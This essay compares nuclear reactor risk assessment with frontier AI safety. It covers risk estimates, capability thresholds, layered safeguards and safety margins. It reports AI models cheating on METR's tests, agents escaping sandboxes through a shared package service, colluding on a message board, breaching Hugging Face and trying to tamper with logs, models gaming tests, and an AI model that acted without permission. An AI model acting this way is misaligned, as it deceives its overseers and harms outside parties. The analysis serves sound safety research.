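The researchers had no comparable records of what AI does for attackers, so they asked experts to reason from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programs that pay people for reporting them. For a given benchmark task, the experts estimated how likely a criminal group would be to succeed at a particular step of an attack using an AI model that could reliably do that task but nothing harder. They gave a best guess,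 the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two. They then discussed their answers and estimated again.

Collecting estimates from experts is slow. For a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, each expert had to make 50 estimates and then make them again in a second round. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For the other eight scenarios, they told an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different invented security experts.

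A computer then drew values at random from the experts' ranges, as in a PRA, and multiplied them to get a spread of results. Each draw used values from only one expert, so that a pessimist's figures stayed together.

### What the cyberattack models showed

With AI as capable as the best models of October 2025, the estimated risk was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. Amateur email fraud had the largest increase, because the estimators thought AI was already good at writing personalized messages and gathering information about victims. The estimated risk was higher still for a hypothetical model that could do every task in both benchmarks. In some scenarios the increase came mainly from AI bringing in more attackers, and in others mainly from AI making attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging.

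The researchers picked scenarios where they expected AI to help, so the result of seven out of nine doesn't mean that it helps with most kinds of attack.

In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by the most capable governments, the estimated risk fell. The AI estimators' explanation was that the AI tools of the time would slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But the researchers found that part of the drop came from the way the estimators described uncertainty. Suppose an attack usually does $1 million of damage but does $41 million one time in 20, for an average of $3 million. An estimator might raise the usual damage to $1.2 million to account for AI, but give a narrow range that leaves out the rare disaster. The average is then $1.2 million, so the calculated risk falls by 60% even though the estimated damage from a typical attack rises.

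The researchers could compare human estimates with the AI model's only for the scenario of ransomware attacks on small companies. The probabilities differed by less than 6% on average, but the AI model's estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attacks and the damage were up to 70% lower. These differences also multiply, so the estimated increase in total risk differed by more than a factor of ten in places. The researchers think the AI model's estimates may be systematically too low, which would affect all eight scenarios that no human panel estimated.

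The human estimates aren't necessarily right. One expert estimated that a figure would be a third as high with AI as without it, apparently having overlooked the starting figure. Another gave the same answer for the easiest and hardest tasks.

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now. They think the results can still help people set priorities, for example by showing which steps of an attack AI helps with most, and that publishing specific figures lets experts see where they disagree. Their warning is sensible, because a company could currently change its estimate tenfold by switching to a different set of estimators, without changing its AI model.

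### Thinner records than a reactor's

Reactor analysts have much better data. If 100 reactors each start two diesel generators once a month, that makes 2,400 starts a year, and at a failure rate of one in 100, analysts have about 24 failures a year to learn from. The generators in use the next year will be mostly the same machines. Analysts can also check their estimates against thousands of reactor-years of operation worldwide.

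Attackers don't publish their failures, and victims often hide successful attacks to protect their reputations. Many of the statistics in the cyber study were two or three years old, and Murray and colleagues found too few reports of incidents involving AI for robust analysis.

Both the AI models and the attackers also change quickly, and attackers, unlike pumps, can change in response to new defenses. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench puzzles, and by October 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% to 60%. The criminal group Cl0p was once known for both locking its victims' files and stealing them, but now increasingly just steals them.

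The difference is partly one of degree. Reactor analysts also rely on expert judgment where records are thin, and the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of core melts was about four times too low compared with the worldwide record. The cyber models have the advantage that ransomware attacks are frequent, so a forecast can be proved wrong within a year or two. One of the models predicts many more ransomware attacks per group once AI can do every BountyBench task, and the researchers expect security companies to be able to see an increase that large. But it may be hard to show that AI caused the increase, because the attackers, the defenses and the AI models are all changing at once.

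This advantage disappears for the disasters that worry people most. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is no relevant history for estimating the risk that people lose control of an AI system. For biological weapons, the lack of recent attacks only puts an upper limit on the risk so far.

The errors in the cyber study push its estimate in both directions. The estimate is higher because the researchers assumed that attackers would get past an AI model's safeguards and left out most of what defenders might do with AI. It is lower because they set the leak to zero and left out attacks that AI makes possible for the first time, which they call unknown unknowns and say would need a different approach.

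All nine risk models depend on benchmark scores, so their estimates would all be too low if testers failed to get an AI model to do its best or if the AI deliberately underperformed. Murray and colleagues call this a "massive common cause" of underestimated risk that would outweigh any other uncertainty in the calculation. In a reactor, a single bad test procedure could mislead analysts about every generator, but they could still correct the error using records of real emergencies.

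### One AI model, three measurements

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into a version of this problem when it tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR gives models a set of programming tasks and estimates the "50% time horizon," the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the set has more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a full day.

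Sol often cheated. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to check its work. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same setup. The result depended on how METR scored those attempts:

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
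|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, dropping those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None reported |

Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have done the task honestly, and counting it as success overstates the ability if it couldn't. Dropping the attempts avoids both problems but leaves METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. For comparison, METR had put an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is about five times the bottom, while for Sol with the cheating dropped it is almost 900 times.

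The interval for METR's usual rule ends at 40 hours, far below the results from the other two rules. It covers the uncertainty that remains after choosing how to score cheating, just as the range in a PRA covers doubt about failure rates but not about the model's structure. The NRC would treat the choice of rule as model uncertainty and ask whether it changes the decision, which it easily could here. If a company required stricter safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, Sol would need them under the other two rules but not under METR's usual one.

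METR published all three figures but considered none of them robust. It judged that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI. It concluded that Sol wouldn't make fully automated AI research possible. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends partly on data from Sol's developer and on a trend that a surprising model would break. METR also noted that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk based on non-public information.

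METR can only discount the cheating it detects, so a model that hid its cheating better would get a higher score and more trust from its testers. METR says it could become more worried about a future model that misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to evade detection.

### Estimates in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on the makers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Companies can meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice or show compliance in other ways, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The institute gave August 2, 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start enforcing the duties. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to only about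 5 to 15 companies.

Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commit to identifying each model's large-scale risks, analyzing them and determining whether they are acceptable. According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, this involves estimating the probability and severity of each risk and comparing the estimates with risk tiers the company defined in advance. The tiers must be measurable.

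Companies don't have to express the estimates as numbers. Ziosi and colleagues list the formats the code accepts:

- a score in words, such as "moderate" or "critical";
- a cell in a table, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact;
- a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros.

An estimate like SaferAI's would fit the last format, but a company could follow the code without ever producing one.

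A company commits to deciding whether to develop, release or use the model based on whether it finds the risks acceptable under its own criteria. On paper, this is closer to a risk-based decision than anything in the NRC's guide for license changes, where a reactor owner can meet the numerical guidelines and still fail for lack of defense in depth. But the NRC, not the reactor owner, sets those guidelines. The AI company's criteria must also include a safety margin, so it can't compare its risk estimate directly with its limit.

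Unlike reactor owners, companies must forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached, and they must do this for each risk with tiers. They can give the forecast as a range of dates or a probability distribution. The code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks on which the available data are not yet conclusive, and says that companies should consider trends in adoption and research when identifying those risks.

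### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

AI developers base their safety frameworks mainly on capability thresholds, which describe abilities that a company treats as signs of danger, such as giving substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers cover similar kinds of risk but use the thresholds differently. Meta treats them as points at which to stop development or not release a model, while Anthropic and OpenAI apply stricter safety and security measures at each successive threshold. These differences make it hard for outsiders to compare companies' decisions.

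OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. In June 2026, METR judged that Sol didn't meet it. METR didn't trust any of its three time-horizon estimates for Sol, so it based its judgment on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around documents it calls Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had also dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. Whatever Anthropic concludes about the risk in such a report, its decision to pause now depends partly on what other companies are doing, whereas a reactor owner can't cite a competitor's plans in a request to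 the NRC.

Some developers also write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a safety case can't rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety.

A company that relies on a capability threshold does not have to estimate how many criminals will use a model or what damage they will do, which are the most difficult parts of a risk calculation. As a result, it cannot say how much risk remains once its safeguards are in place.

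### Binding numerical limits

That gap is the best argument for numerical limits on risk. Murray and colleagues point to aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent a safe landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. The agency sets this limit, not the manufacturers, and it is the same for all of them. Errors in numerical forecasts are also easier to notice. If a company predicts a tenfold increase in damage and none appears, somebody has to find out why, whereas a prediction of "significantly" more damage is hard to refute.

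Suppose a government decided that an AI model may add no more than $1 billion a year to the damage from ransomware. If the modeled scenario represents a fifth of all ransomware, its share of the limit is $200 million. If the AI model would add $500 million in that scenario without safeguards, the safeguards have to prevent at least 60% of that damage.

The government chose the $1 billion figure. All the other figures are estimates, and the fifth is probably the weakest, since the cyber study's researchers say they would need many more models to cover most of the risk. A company that had to stay under the limit would also have an incentive to leave out scenarios and to prefer estimators who give low figures. Murray and colleagues want regulators to be able to set such limits eventually, but they don't offer their current figures for that purpose.

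### Numbers that inform a decision

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung set out an early version of a middle position in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). They recommended that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds for decisions. They argued that limits on risk are more principled, but that capabilities are easier to measure reliably. They thought that risk estimates should have a more direct role if they became more reliable, and that regulators ultimately had the most legitimacy to set the limits.

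In the ransomware example, a company might limit the damage its model adds to $100 million a year. Analysts would estimate which BountyBench task a model would have to complete to do that much harm, and the company would tighten its safeguards once its model could do the task. This lets the company settle the uncertain risk estimate before it is under pressure to launch a finished product.

The weakness is that the threshold then hides any error in the estimate, and people may forget that the estimate was a guess. The claim that capabilities can be measured reliably also looks weaker than it did in 2024, because when METR tested Sol, three ways of scoring the same tests gave results that differed by a factor of more than 20. Capabilities are still easier to measure than damage, because testers can at least repeat a test.

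The cyber study comes close to this position for now, since it proposes using its results to compare risks and set priorities. Ziosi and colleagues add that developers have little guidance on how to fit test results into a wider risk model, so "informing" a decision can mean almost anything.

### Waiting for better methods

One argument for leaving numbers out altogether is that a bad number can do harm. Ziosi and colleagues report the main reasons for this position, though they don't take it themselves. A single score can compress a great deal of uncertainty and look more precise than it is, especially when people use it to compare very different risks. Some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to express as a probability and a sum of money. There is also no agreed way to add up the risks from cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation to decide whether a model as a whole is acceptable.

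Among the nuclear writers, Wortman and Kee come closest to this view in rejecting any calculated probability that undiscovered failures will defeat a plant's protections.

Companies keep releasing models while risk estimates are delayed, and each release implies a judgment that the risk is acceptable. Without an estimate, nobody can see what that judgment assumed. Methods also improve when people publish figures and others find the mistakes. Researchers noticed that a risk estimate looked wrong, which led them to discover that narrow ranges had lowered it.

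### Which position nuclear practice supports

Nuclear practice mostly supports the middle position. In 1999, the NRC's commissioners had 24 years of experience since the Reactor Safety Study and far better data than anyone has about AI, and they still refused to base decisions on risk estimates alone. It would be strange to give AI risk estimates more weight than that when they are less reliable.

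The same history is a reason not to wait. Early PRAs identified the accident in which reactor water escapes through low-pressure pipes, which was useful even though the probabilities were rough. The Commission adopted its policy of using PRA in all regulatory matters 20 years after the first study, but it didn't tell people to stop calculating in the meantime.

The NRC does treat its numerical limits as firm where owners approve certain changes themselves, but under the July 2026 proposal it would have to accept the PRA's hazard models first. The agency would thus give a number more weight when someone independent had checked the model behind it. No regulator has done that for an estimate of AI risk, and METR's limited access to OpenAI's information suggests that much would have to change first.

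The middle position also depends on having something else to weigh against the estimate. The NRC can treat the estimate as one input because a reactor must have a containment, emergency cooling and spare capacity regardless of the estimate. If an AI company lets an estimate inform its decision but has no other requirement that the model could fail, the decision depends on the estimate alone.

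## Layered safeguards and safety margins for AI systems

AI developers claim to have protections that don't depend on a risk estimate. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI calls its approach "defense in depth." It has four layers: training models to behave as intended (alignment), running them in closed-off computer environments (sandboxes), blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring what the models do.

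The argument for keeping safety layers regardless of the estimated risk depends on the layers working against dangers nobody has listed. A nuclear reactor's containment building does this because it holds in radioactivity no matter what melted the core. But a filter that stops an AI model from explaining how to make nerve gas would not stop an AI agent (a model that acts on its own, using tools such as a web browser) from breaking into another company's computers to find the answers to a test.

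### The layers developers claim

Sorted by the job they do, the usual AI safeguards look like this:

| Job | Safeguards | Use against a cause nobody listed |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Training a model to behave and to refuse dangerous requests; filters on requests and answers | Only if the training carries over to the new situation; filters cover the dangers their designers chose |
| Containment | Sandboxes, network isolation, limited permissions, security against theft of the model; monitoring and human review | Good while the barrier holds, or if somebody acts on the alarm in time |
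| Mitigation | Shutting models down, warning victims, repairing damage; the victims' own defenses | Good, but the harm has already begun |

Monitoring is the hardest safeguard to classify because it can detect a problem but can't contain it. A company that monitors its models also needs a means of stopping them.

Until recently, developers put most of their effort into prevention. According to the forum post *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research*, OpenAI described five layers in October 2025: value alignment, goal alignment, reliability, adversarial robustness and systemic safety. The first four are qualities of the model. By November 2026, OpenAI had four layers, and only one was a quality of the model. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* argues that the whole field had the same imbalance. People who work on AI safety endorsed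 defense in depth in principle, but alignment received by far the most attention and money.

### Who requires them

Companies set most of the requirements for themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve company policies for keeping the risks of advanced models acceptable, the first from September 2023. Laws now back some of these commitments. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company handles the risks covered by California's law on frontier AI and the EU's AI Act. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and, for the risk that a model gets around human oversight, to some that it uses only internally. It may therefore not cover a prototype still in testing.

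On September 28, 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for nuclear power.

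The proposal covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers would, among other things, fix training tasks that reward cheating, attack their own sandboxes with partly trained models to find gaps, keep records that agents can't alter, and set up an alarm that automatically pauses a training run. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they don't cover a model's later use inside or outside the company.

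OpenAI recommends that the automated graders that assign rewards should not see a model's written reasoning. Monitors read that reasoning to find out what the model is planning. If training punished reasoning that looked bad, the model might learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while behaving the same way. The two safeguards would then not be independent, because training meant to prevent bad behavior would have weakened monitoring. Nuclear engineers worry about the same kind of dependence, in which one system's failure can disable another.

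Three US agencies published guidance for AI incidents during training and testing on October 16, 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the guidance asks operators to give agents only the access they need, to have a policy for shutting them down if a monitor fails, and to check that every containment layer works before restarting. These would make good deterministic requirements, since none depends on how likely an escape is. But the guidance is voluntary, and American regulators can't yet refuse a training run because it has one barrier where it should have two. OpenAI itself has asked Congress for mandatory rules, according to Lehane's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). The blogger Zvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a joint standards body by early 2027.

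### Training methods with the same weaknesses

Developers combine several methods of alignment training, but how much protection the combination gives depends on how often the methods fail together. Dung and Mai (2025) illustrate this in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* with ten methods that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion. If the methods always fail in the same circumstances, they fail together one time in ten, and nine of them add no protection. Even if only 5% of each method's failures came from a cause that defeats them all, as in the earlier example of duplicate pumps, all ten would fail together about once in 200.

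Dung and Mai then took seven real methods and seven conditions that might defeat them, and judged from the research literature which methods each condition threatens. Five of the methods work roughly as follows:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training favors the kind they prefer.
- **AI feedback:** another AI does the rating, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will do better than its teacher.
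- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person picks the winner.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find patterns inside the model that go with traits such as honesty, and adjust them.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models become extremely capable, or improve in a sudden jump | At risk | At risk | At risk | At risk | Holds |
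| A model only pretends to share its developers' aims | At risk | At risk | At risk | Holds | At risk |
| AI systems collude | Holds | At risk | At risk | At risk | Holds |
| Narrow training on bad examples spoils behavior generally | At risk | At risk | At risk | At risk | Holds |
| Judging an answer is as hard as producing it | At risk | At risk | At risk | At risk | Holds |
| Good behavior in training doesn't carry over elsewhere | At risk | At risk | At risk | At risk | At risk |

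The first three columns are almost identical. Developers can add these methods cheaply to their existing way of building models, which is largely why the methods share weaknesses. All three start from the same kind of model and assume that somebody can tell a good answer from a bad one, so a company that uses all of them could see them fail for the same reason.

Debate and representation engineering share only the last row of the table, so Dung and Mai want more research on combining them. It is not yet known whether debate works in practice. The two methods missing from the table have the fewest weaknesses in theory. One is to build a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals, and the other is to have people break every task into small pieces for weaker AIs. Both would probably produce less capable models, which is the seventh condition. Companies that compete on capability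 may not accept this, just as the owner of the invented plant would rather not pay for a containment.

The table records judgments, and Dung and Mai call the exercise exploratory. "At risk" means only that the chance of failure isn't negligible, so two methods could share a weakness that rarely matters. The analysis also leaves out monitoring and containment, which Dung and Mai think are promising additions because they work so differently from training.

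Measuring how often safeguards fail together would resolve much of the uncertainty about how well they protect in combination. If a filter misses 10% of dangerous actions and a second AI that reviews each action also misses 10%, the share that gets past both could be anywhere from zero to 10%, and would be 1% if their mistakes were independent. A company needs to know that combined share. AI has nothing comparable to the NRC's database of common-cause failures. However, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has asked companies to log their agents' misbehavior systematically and to investigate the worst cases, ideally with independent researchers.

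### The breach of Hugging Face

The best evidence so far about how layered AI safeguards fail comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Agents in the test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently because they expected to find solutions there. OpenAI gives its account of what happened to each layer in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

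Training had made the problem worse by rewarding the models, on some tasks, for cheating and for probing the computers they ran on. Both behaviors became more common over the training runs that led up to the breach. OpenAI had deliberately switched off its filters because refusals would have kept the test from measuring what the models could do. Chernobyl's operators had also disabled safety equipment for a test.

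Isolation failed next. The agents ran in separate sandboxes without direct internet access, but all of them could reach one internal service that supplied software packages, and many used the same credential for it. They turned the service into a message board, and previously unknown flaws in it gave them a route to the internet. About 1,200 agents used the board over the week of the breach, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Their sandboxes were not independent barriers because they shared this service, much as the cables at Browns Ferry shared a room.

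The alarms worked, but people didn't act on them. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and investigators traced the activity to the test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after the service had crashed, staff found that agents had taken control of it. The staff took the service offline, repaired it and resumed the tests two days later. On July 8, agents were exploiting a different flaw. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) counts this among several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

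Two shared causes explain most of this. The purpose of the test removed one layer, and the package service was the weak point of another. OpenAI's engineers couldn't have known about the flaws in the service, but they could have asked the structuralist's question, "What if this service fails?" Nothing else stood between the agents and the internet. AI as Normal Technology argues that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the breach, while OpenAI stresses that the flaws were new. Both can be right, because a second barrier is useful mainly against unknown flaws in the first.

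The test itself also pushed the agents to look for ways out of the sandbox. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Sandbox designers would not naturally think of a badly written test question as a threat to the sandbox.

Mitigation ended the incident, starting with Hugging Face's defenses. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, three days after it ended, and replaced two of the stolen credentials. The next day, OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were safe. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were involved until July 20, after another internal alert. It then stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and later shut down the family of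 models behind the attack.

Less is publicly documented about the early warnings than about the breach. OpenAI limited the outside review to July 7–13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), so what is known about May and June comes from the company's own account. Three reviewers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that the agents had tried to tamper with logs to fool the scorer. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw changed the logs its monitors rely on.

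### Whether the missing layers would have held

OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its products would have made a large difference. With the instructions and software that customers get, its models' tendency to attack computers outside the task can fall more than a hundredfold. A second AI that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in the recordings that OpenAI tested. When OpenAI replayed the July recordings through its new monitoring system, the alarm came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

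These results are encouraging, but OpenAI tuned its detection with the July incident in mind, so replaying that incident is an easy test of the new system. The recorded agents also couldn't change their behavior in response to the new monitors. And an earlier alarm would have changed little if the person who received it had made the same decision as the staff in June. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

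A better test of layered safeguards came in September, two months after the breach, when a model in training used a mistake in the network settings to reach the live internet. Isolation had failed again, but this time the monitoring system flagged the access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. The model used its access to query a public chatbot, and OpenAI paused training on its most capable models. The other layers worked when isolation failed, as defense in depth predicts. But the model did little with its access, so the episode doesn't show how much harm the monitoring could prevent.

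Containment has failed at companies other than OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* also mentions Anthropic's disclosure that its Claude models had got out of misconfigured tests and breached three companies. When a test is misconfigured, the barrier is open before any agent tries to get through it, like a containment valve left open by mistake. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

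If the companies share a supplier, one fault could affect several of them. The package software that failed at OpenAI came from JFrog, which also sells it to other customers, so OpenAI reported the flaws to JFrog. Outside testers could also be a shared source of faults, because several developers hire the same few. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI has said that other incidents involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the testing firm Irregular were separate from the Hugging Face breach. A shared tester with a badly configured network would still be what nuclear engineers call a common cause.

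### What a margin could be

AI developers have looked for an equivalent of a reactor's temperature margin, and the earliest serious attempt was in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. Anthropic measured growth in "effective compute," the computing power used for training, adjusted for improvements in method. It committed to testing its models every time effective compute grew fourfold, and to designing the tests to give warning at about one-sixth of the level it considered dangerous.

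A model that falls just short of the warning level may grow fourfold by the next test. Because the danger point is six times the warning level, the model would still be a factor of 1.5 below danger, so the buffer covers the growth between tests. But if the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability, and it was really twice as advanced as it seemed, it would then be at eight times the warning level, past the danger point.

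Effective compute is also a worse basis for a safety margin than temperature, because it measures what goes into a model, and nobody knows how much danger each increase adds. Engineers can heat samples of cladding until they fail, so they know roughly where the limit is, but nobody wants to find out by experiment when an AI model becomes catastrophic. A sixfold gap in effective compute might be wide for one kind of danger and no gap at all for another. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

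A buffer of this kind also disappears even if everyone follows the rules. Six inches of steel at Davis-Besse took years to corrode, but if the effective compute of a company's best models doubled every four months, a sixfold buffer would last about ten months.

### Treating a model as dangerous in case it is

OpenAI has used a simpler margin that needs no scale. If it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it acts as though the model has. In December 2025, it was planning as if each new model could pose a "high" cybersecurity risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk*). In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the next threshold, "Critical." The company had paused internal work on Astra until it could meet stricter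 security controls.

This resembles the NRC's 2026 proposal to sort accidents by the upper end of the uncertainty range. Doubt about the measurement leads to stricter treatment, so the company has less to gain from a vague test. The practice only works if somebody suspects that the model is near the threshold, so it doesn't protect against abilities that nobody is testing for. A company can also run out of stricter classes quickly. Only eight months passed between the two announcements, and Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's framework.

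Under a general commitment in the EU's Code of Practice, a company has to leave a safety margin that suits the risk. The margin must allow for changes in the danger, such as model abilities that improve after the assessment; weaknesses in the assessment, such as tests that fail to bring out what the model can do; and safeguards that people get around or switch off.

This is a good description of what went wrong at OpenAI in July, but it gives no unit or size. A company that describes its risks as "moderate" or "high" can't leave a 10% margin between them. It would have to treat a moderate risk as a high one when in doubt, as OpenAI does.

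### Tests that understate what a model can do

All of these margins depend on measurements. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted cheating. A sixfold buffer wouldn't have covered that difference. Models may also notice that they are being tested. OpenAI's September proposal would have developers track this awareness and stop if it passes a set level, because a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test makes every measurement misleading at once.

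Tests can also measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes what happened when its staff began to use a model built for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole sessions before allowing limited use again. No safety margin on the old tests would have helped, because they did not measure these failures. It did help that OpenAI had begun with limited internal use and could stop it.

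Time is one quantity in AI safety that has a physical unit. In the replay of the July breach, the alarm came more than 30 hours before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's staff have 30 minutes to dismiss an alarm or pause the work. That leaves a large margin, which depends little on what the agents are doing and so also covers causes nobody listed. The margin shrinks as agents get faster. Agents ten times as fast would still leave three hours, but agents a hundred times as fast would leave 18 minutes, and the damage would be done before the staff's 30 minutes were up. OpenAI says it is working on a system that stops a test if nobody answers the alarm.

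### Attackers who look for the gaps

Many engineers would object that this approach borrows too much from reactor safety. Multiplying the failure rates of independent layers assumes that failures happen by chance, as when a pipe breaks. But hackers look for the weakest point in a system, and so do AI agents given an impossible task. If two independent layers each let through one attempt in 100, random attempts get past both about once in 10,000 tries. An attacker who can tell which layer stopped an attempt can beat one layer, reuse what worked, and then work on the other, which takes about 200 attempts in total.

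That is a strong reason not to multiply failure rates for AI safeguards. It is a weaker reason to do without layers, because repeated attempts also make an attacker easier to detect. Suppose a filter lets through one dangerous request in 100. Someone who can try 300 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one through, but if the company closes their account after five suspicious requests, the chance is about 5%. Closing accounts is worthwhile because it limits how often anyone can test the filter. However, the attacker can open another account, and someone with their own copy of a model can take as long as they need to remove its safeguards.

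AI as Normal Technology goes further and argues that neither alignment nor control helps against malicious users, so society needs defenses further downstream, such as more secure software. This claim seems too strong for models that people can reach only through a company's servers, where refusals and filters stop some malicious users. For models that anyone can download, the claim is about right. The remaining layers would then be software repairs and medical countermeasures, which have the advantage of working whichever model the attacker used.

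### One reactor and a thousand uses

A reactor's containment building can protect against accidents nobody has imagined because nearly all the harm a reactor can do comes from escaping radioactivity. Harm from an AI model has no such common path, since the same model may write fraudulent emails for one user and help another with a dangerous experiment. Ziosi and colleagues note that what a model can do depends on its instructions and on the tools and software around it. They add that most standards for managing AI risk were written when AI systems were narrow and had a single purpose.

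The comparison holds much better during training and testing than this suggests. Whatever an agent in a sandbox intends, it has to get out before it can hurt anyone else, so cutting off its network access is a fair equivalent of a reactor's containment. OpenAI now believes that frontier training should take place without live internet access. The comparison breaks down in deployment. A company sells a model by connecting it to the world, so it has to open the barrier that protects best against the unforeseen, as if a reactor had to run with its containment open. OpenAI writes that it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, and that alignment and other controls become more important as models gain access. According to Dung and Mai's analysis, the alignment methods that are cheapest to use share almost all their weaknesses, so they may well fail together.

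AI as Normal Technology recommends identifying specific risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and building defenses against each. This is sensible advice for the risks identified, but any such list can leave risks out.

### A design that changes every few months

The NRC added layers to its rules for water-cooled reactors over decades, as experience exposed weaknesses. An AI company may replace its best model within months, and the next one is not necessarily safer. Zvi reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. Astra was less honest about what it had done and more inclined to act without permission. A good safety record for one model is therefore weak evidence about its successor.

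Layers outside the model last longer because a network barrier or an alarm doesn't have to change when the model does, and experience with it accumulates. But unlike a reactor's containment building, a sandbox has to contain a more capable system each year. OpenAI tries to keep up by having teams of its strongest models continuously attack the barriers, to test whether they hold against its current models. Sandbox failures are frequent, which gives companies one advantage over the nuclear industry. They learned within a single summer that their sandboxes leaked, mostly before the leaks did serious harm.

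### Copies that share one flaw

Copies of a model are more alike than any two pumps, so if one agent is willing to break out of a sandbox, the others running the same model probably are too. At OpenAI, the agents also passed on what they had learned. Adding a hundred more agents of the same kind would therefore not have been a sensible check on the first hundred.

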